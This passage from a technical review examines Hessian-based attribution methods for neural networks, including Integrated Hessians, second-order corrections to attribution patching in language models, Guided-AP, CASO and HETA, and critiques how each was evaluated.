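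The low correlations for the maximum and minimum are also due more to the test than to the methods. For max(x1, x2) at (2, 3) with a zero reference, the term is 3, but the mixed difference is 3 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −2, because each feature alone raises the output. A faithful score should therefore be negative, but a high positive score does better on the test.

The Shapley interaction index confirms this. With only five features, Janizek and colleagues could compute it from every combination of present and absent features instead of sampling. When the model is a sum of terms with two features each, the mixed difference for a pair doesn't depend on the other features, so the index equals that difference exactly. Yet its correlation with the supposedly true interactions was only 0.271. The slightly higher correlation for Integrated Hessians, 0.313, therefore doesn't make that method more faithful.

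The perfect results over all inputs are not very informative either. The features are independent and have the same distribution, and the terms have similar forms, so any score proportional to a term's weight will rank the pairs correctly on average. A method that infers interactions from the network's weights, without using derivatives or outputs, still reached 0.855 and 0.878.

### The same method, opposite verdicts

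Two studies got very different results for Integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues conclude that it was consistently among the best methods, while Jumelet and Zuidema write that it consistently fails to find the right interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema overstate their own results, since the method scored a perfect 1.00 on the identity rule with well-formed reference strings.

This may partly be because researchers were testing their own methods. In the tests by Janizek and colleagues and Eberle and colleagues, their own method came first or tied for first. Jumelet and Zuidema had less at stake, although several of the combinations of method and reference input they tested were new. Authors also choose the task, and they have more reason to adjust their own method than the formulas they compare it with.

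The features probably matter more, though. In the simulated regressions, every feature is continuous with an average of zero, so zero is both a typical value and a natural reference, and the network was trained on plenty of inputs between zero and the input being explained. In the formal languages, the features are symbols, zero represents none of them, and nothing between zero and a symbol is a real input. Following a path from zero to the input, or multiplying a slope by the distance from zero, therefore makes sense for these continuous features but not for symbols.

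The simulated features are also independent, which makes a network's accuracy much stronger evidence that it has learned the known interactions. When features are strongly correlated, as they often are in real data, an accurate network may have learned x1² in place of x1·x2.

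## Using second derivatives to correct an estimate or search for candidates

Besides scoring pairs of features, researchers use the Hessian to correct estimates of how much the output changes when many numbers change at once, and to select candidates for a slower method to examine. Both tasks are easier than scoring, so a Hessian that works well for them can still give misleading scores for individual pairs.

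A second-order correction only has to get the total change in output right, whether or not the features interact. Suppose we move both features from 0 to 1 in two models, x1·x2 and (x1² + x2²)/2. In both models, the output rises from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is zero, and the second-order term supplies the missing 1. The change in x1·x2 comes entirely from interaction, but (x1² + x2²)/2 is additive.

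A Hessian-based search only has to list the right pairs. Errors in the size of their scores do no harm, because a slower method computes the correct scores afterwards.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers have tested the correction most thoroughly inside language models, where they want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour. *Activation patching* measures this experimentally. We run the model on two similar prompts, such as one about Mary and one with the names swapped. We then rerun it on one of them, replacing the activation of a single component, such as an attention head, with its value from the other prompt. The change in output is that component's effect.

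Each component needs its own run, and a large model has thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects from one gradient. Let a be the component's activation, δ the change we would make to it, M the output and g the gradient of M at a:

- exact effect: M(a + δ) − M(a)
- estimate: g·δ, the sum of g_i δ_i over the numbers in the activation

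This is Gradient × Input with the actual change δ in place of the input value, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the slope stays constant.

To correct it, imagine moving from a to a + δ in a straight line. At the start, the output changes at the rate g·δ. That rate itself changes at the rate δᵀHδ, which is short for the sum of δ_i δ_j H_ij over all i and j. If the rate of change grows or shrinks steadily, its average over the whole step is its value at the halfway point, so

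M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The extra term can be computed from one Hessian-vector product, Hδ, without forming the full Hessian. The term is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. This equals half the sum of all the Hessian × Input scores, again with δ in place of the input, so the correction doesn't need the individual scores.

The formula is exact if the Hessian is constant along the line, but the correction can make the estimate worse if the Hessian changes a lot. For 1 − e^−x, a step from 0 to 3 raises the output by 0.95. The gradient estimate is 3, and the second-order term subtracts 4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5. The correction increases the error from 2.05 to 2.45 and gives the wrong sign. Splitting the step into five equal parts and correcting the estimate for each part gives a total of 0.88.

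### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the correction on models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In another, it has to complete a factual statement, and the second prompt has a random token in one position. The output M is the log-probability of the correct next token. For the five components with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors and divided by the range of the true effects. These are some of the results, in percent:

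| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
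| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

The one-step correction helped in every case except Pythia-410M on names, where it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the activations change too much in that case for the curvature at the start to describe the whole step, as in the example of 1 − e^−x. In theory, the error left after a K-step correction is at most proportional to 1/K², and five steps brought the error below that of the plain gradient.

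On facts, no version helped much. For the five attention heads of Pythia-410M that matter most to the prediction, the error fell only from 68.65% to 65.58%. Taking the median over all components makes the improvement look larger. For all the attention heads in this model, the median relative error fell from 4.1% to 1.1%, but most of them barely affect the prediction.

Curvature may not be the main cause of these remaining errors. Integrated Gradients along the line from a to a + δ converges to the exact effect as the number of steps grows, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the most accurate result one could hope for. Yet for Pythia-410M on names, its error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with 35. A converging estimate should not get worse with over three times as many steps. The gradients and the direct measurements may therefore not describe exactly the same intervention, in which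 case no second-order term could remove the error.

In GPT-2, the correction found components that the gradient had missed. In the name task, an attention head that detects repeated words has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the one-step correction estimated 0.404 and ranked it 12th. In a task about which years can follow a given year, the five-step correction raised the share of the true top five heads found from 70.1% to 83.2%.

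The curvature has to be computed through the whole network. Zhang and Wang also tried a shortcut that uses only the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, but this gave errors above 750% because it leaves out all the layers after the neuron.

They also found that Integrated Hessians was less accurate than the multi-step correction, and argue that it gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼ instead of ½. That weight covers only the second-derivative part of the score. Each feature's own term also contains an average of the slope along the line, and when the Hessian is constant, these averages contribute another ¼. The complete scores therefore give δᵀHδ the correct weight of ½, as they must to add up to the exact change in output.

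### A correction that takes longer than the exact answer

For one component, the correction requires a forward pass and two backward passes, while activation patching gives the exact effect with a single forward pass. The correction therefore only makes sense if many components can share the computation.

Zhang and Wang describe a way to share the calculation across components. They multiply the Hessian by the changes of all components at once, then read off each component's part. But that part also includes the component's interactions with all the others. For example, for x1·x2 at (0, 0) with a change of 1 in each feature, changing either feature alone has no effect, so both corrections should be 0, but the shared calculation gives ½ for each.

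Interactions between attention heads can be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares each head's own second derivative with its cross terms, the second derivatives it shares with other heads. Across all 1,152 heads of the language model Qwen3-8B, the square root of the sum of the squared cross terms was 77 times the head's own second derivative for the median head.

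Two of the three authors had developed the Hessian correction, but their new method, Guided-AP, mostly does without it. Within a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching often share a sign, so measuring a few neurons exactly tells us something about the rest. For each layer, Guided-AP works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimated effect and divide them into eight equal groups.
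2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group.
3. Take the median error of those 64 estimates.
4. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimates for all the neurons not measured.

They compared the methods on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, using 30 groups of prompts per task. Here the error is the sum of the absolute errors over all neurons, divided by the sum of the absolute effects. The times are seconds per layer:

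| Method | Names: error | Names: time | Facts: error | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Measure the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| One-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Five-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 | 1.757% | 169.15 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.230% | 1.30 |
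| Measure every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. It improved accuracy only slightly, mainly because it covers so few neurons rather than because of the Hessian. Even perfect values for a few hundred neurons would leave the errors of the other 14,000 unchanged. Guided-AP does better because it also adjusts the neurons it doesn't measure.

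The median error has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the name task on Gemma-2-9B, the error was 1.93 times as high as without the shift.

A version of the method uses errors measured on earlier prompts to correct the estimate of each attention head's average effect over many new prompts. On the facts task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On the names task, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. This version measured errors mostly on prompts where a head's estimated effect was large, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these errors were not representative of those on other prompts.

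Despite these failures, there is a strong case for exact measurements whenever the question concerns one component at a time. The Hessian correction is still attractive when compute allows only a few backward passes, but it then mixes in interactions it was not meant to measure.

### When the second-order term changes nothing

A second-order term can be large and still leave the explanation the same. In 2019, Singla and colleagues studied this for image classifiers built from ReLUs. They looked for the small change Δ to an image that would raise the classifier's loss the most, and used the size of each entry of Δ as that pixel's importance. With the second-order term, Δ maximises

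g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ·(squared length of Δ)

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss, and λ keeps the change small. They call the version with the Hessian CASO and the version without it CAFO. Both can also include a penalty that favours changes to few pixels, which they switched off to isolate the effect of the Hessian.

Without the Hessian, the best Δ is a multiple of the gradient g. Including the Hessian H changes this to (2λI − H)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. If g is an eigenvector of H, the new Δ is also a multiple of g, so the two importance maps look identical after rescaling, however large the second-order term is.

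Singla and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit under three conditions:

- The predicted class has a probability close to 1.
- All the other classes share the remaining probability equally.
- The number of classes c grows without limit, while the remaining probability goes to zero.

In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the loss comes entirely from the step after the logits. Suppose there are c classes, and each one except the predicted class has the same small probability ε. As a function of the logits, the loss then has a curvature of about cε in the direction of its gradient and only about ε in c − 2 other directions. With 1,000 classes, the squares of the smaller curvatures add up to about 0.1% of the square of the large one, so the Hessian is close to rank one.

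The two maps can agree without a large number of classes. With two classes, the Hessian has exactly one direction of nonzero curvature at any confidence, and it is the gradient's direction. The maps can differ when a handful of classes compete. For example, if two classes share the remaining probability equally, each with a small probability ε, the Hessian has curvatures of about 3ε and ε, so it is far from having a single direction.

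Singla and colleagues used ResNet-50 to compute both maps for 1,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The maps were nearly the same when the network was confident but differed when it wasn't. A network with some smooth sigmoid functions showed a similar trend.

Part of this agreement may have a simpler cause, the choice of λ. The paper sets λ to L/2 + 10, where L is the largest curvature of the loss, so 2λI − H stretches every direction by a factor between 20 and 20 + L. The loss is nearly flat for a confident prediction, so L may be small. If it is much smaller than 20, the factors are almost equal and the result is close to a multiple of the gradient, whatever the Hessian's structure.

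The test also doesn't show which map is better when the two differ. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful for uncertain predictions, but they judged the maps by eye.

### Adding curvature to a token's score

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution*, or HETA, uses the Hessian to score single tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, want to know how much each earlier token contributed to the next one. They multiply and add three quantities:

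score of token i = M_i · (β·S_i + γ·K_i)

- M_i estimates how much information flows from token i to the predicted position through the model's attention layers.
- S_i measures the curvature of the log-probability of the predicted token along the numbers that represent token i.
- K_i measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when we mask token i.

The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

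The argument for S_i is that a gradient can be zero even when a larger change would affect the output. By Taylor's theorem, if a smooth model's curvature is at most C everywhere along a step δ, the error of a gradient-only estimate is at most half of C times the squared length of δ. But the error depends on the curvature along the step, and HETA computes curvature only at the input.

The example Pramanik and colleagues use, softplus, shows the difference. They point out that this function, log(1 + e^z), has almost no slope when z is very negative. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. Moving to z = 0 raises the output by 0.693. The gradient alone gives an estimate of 0.0005, and adding the second-order term increases it to only 0.0027.

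S_i also doesn't measure interactions between tokens, because it leaves out the second derivatives between different tokens. To estimate it, Pramanik and colleagues multiply the Hessian by random vectors that are zero outside token i, keep only the product's entries for token i, and add up their absolute values. If each token were a single number, both tokens in x1·x2 would get a curvature of 0, even though the output depends entirely on their interaction. Both tokens in the additive model x1² + x2² would get 2.

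In the main reported results, HETA had the highest score for every combination of model, dataset and measure. One test perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how the model's predictions shift. On this test, using GPT-J and a task about related words far apart in a text, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05.

But the test resembles K_i, which also removes information about tokens and measures how the predictions change, so the advantage may have little to do with curvature. The main ablation doesn't resolve this, because none of its versions combined M_i with K_i and left out only the Hessian. Pramanik and colleagues found that the full method did better than five reduced versions: M_i alone, S_i alone, K_i alone, and two that used both S_i and K_i, with the information flow either left out or set equal for all tokens.

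Another test used 2,000 texts, each joining a story passage to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. A good method should put its scores on the science passage. The measure is the share of the total score on important tokens in the science passage minus the share on important tokens in the story. Since the scores are non-negative and sum to 1, this difference can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10. The calculation must have differed from the definition, so the size of HETA's lead on this measure is hard to interpret.

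### Searching for candidates

A search helps most when there are too many pairs to measure. With 500 features, computing the Hessian takes about 5% of the work of measuring the mixed differences for all pairs. Computing the Hessian and then measuring only the 1,000 pairs with the largest entries takes about 6%.

*H-Sets* (2026) finds interacting pairs of pixels with the Hessian, joins the pairs into groups, and scores the groups with a different rule.

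The slower method can remove wrong pairs from the Hessian's list but can't add pairs missing from it. Saturated pairs, such as the capped sum at (1, 1), would never be tested, and in a ReLU network without smoothing the entire list would be arbitrary. Computing the Hessian at several inputs, or along a path, makes omissions less likely.

Good final scores are therefore weak evidence that the Hessian stage helps. A better test would measure the interaction of every pair on a small problem and count how many of the strongest pairs the Hessian's list contains. It would then do the same count for lists of equal length drawn at random or ranked by the product of gradients. If those lists contained as many of the strongest pairs, the second derivatives would have added nothing.

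Zhang and Wang test a search of this kind for single components. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

A high value means the gradient estimate is suspect. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large. That many false alarms would be a serious problem in a final score, but here they only lead to unnecessary checks.

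Zhang and Wang propose applying the second-order correction only to the flagged components. But the score already contains the correction term, so anyone who has computed the score can apply the one-step correction to every component without extra computation. The flags are more useful for deciding which effects to measure exactly.

Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that tend to have large curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors on 50 earlier prompts, then measured those heads exactly on new prompts. For a projected 10,000 prompts and 128 measured heads per prompt, this lowered the error on facts by 31% in Qwen3-8B and 35% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with spending the same total computing time on the heads with the largest gradient estimates. With only 16 heads per prompt, the search raised the error by 17% and 5%, because choosing the largest estimates already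 found the worst errors.

The same tools could search for pairs of components that work together. If we patch components i and j together, the second-order estimate of their interaction is δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, where H_ij is now the block of second derivatives that links the two. One Hessian-vector product per component is enough to estimate every pair, because the product for component j gives H_ijδ_j for every other component i. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they expect the number of products to grow with the square of the number of components. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 products would cover all 523,776 pairs, and activation patching could then measure the mixed differences of the most promising ones.
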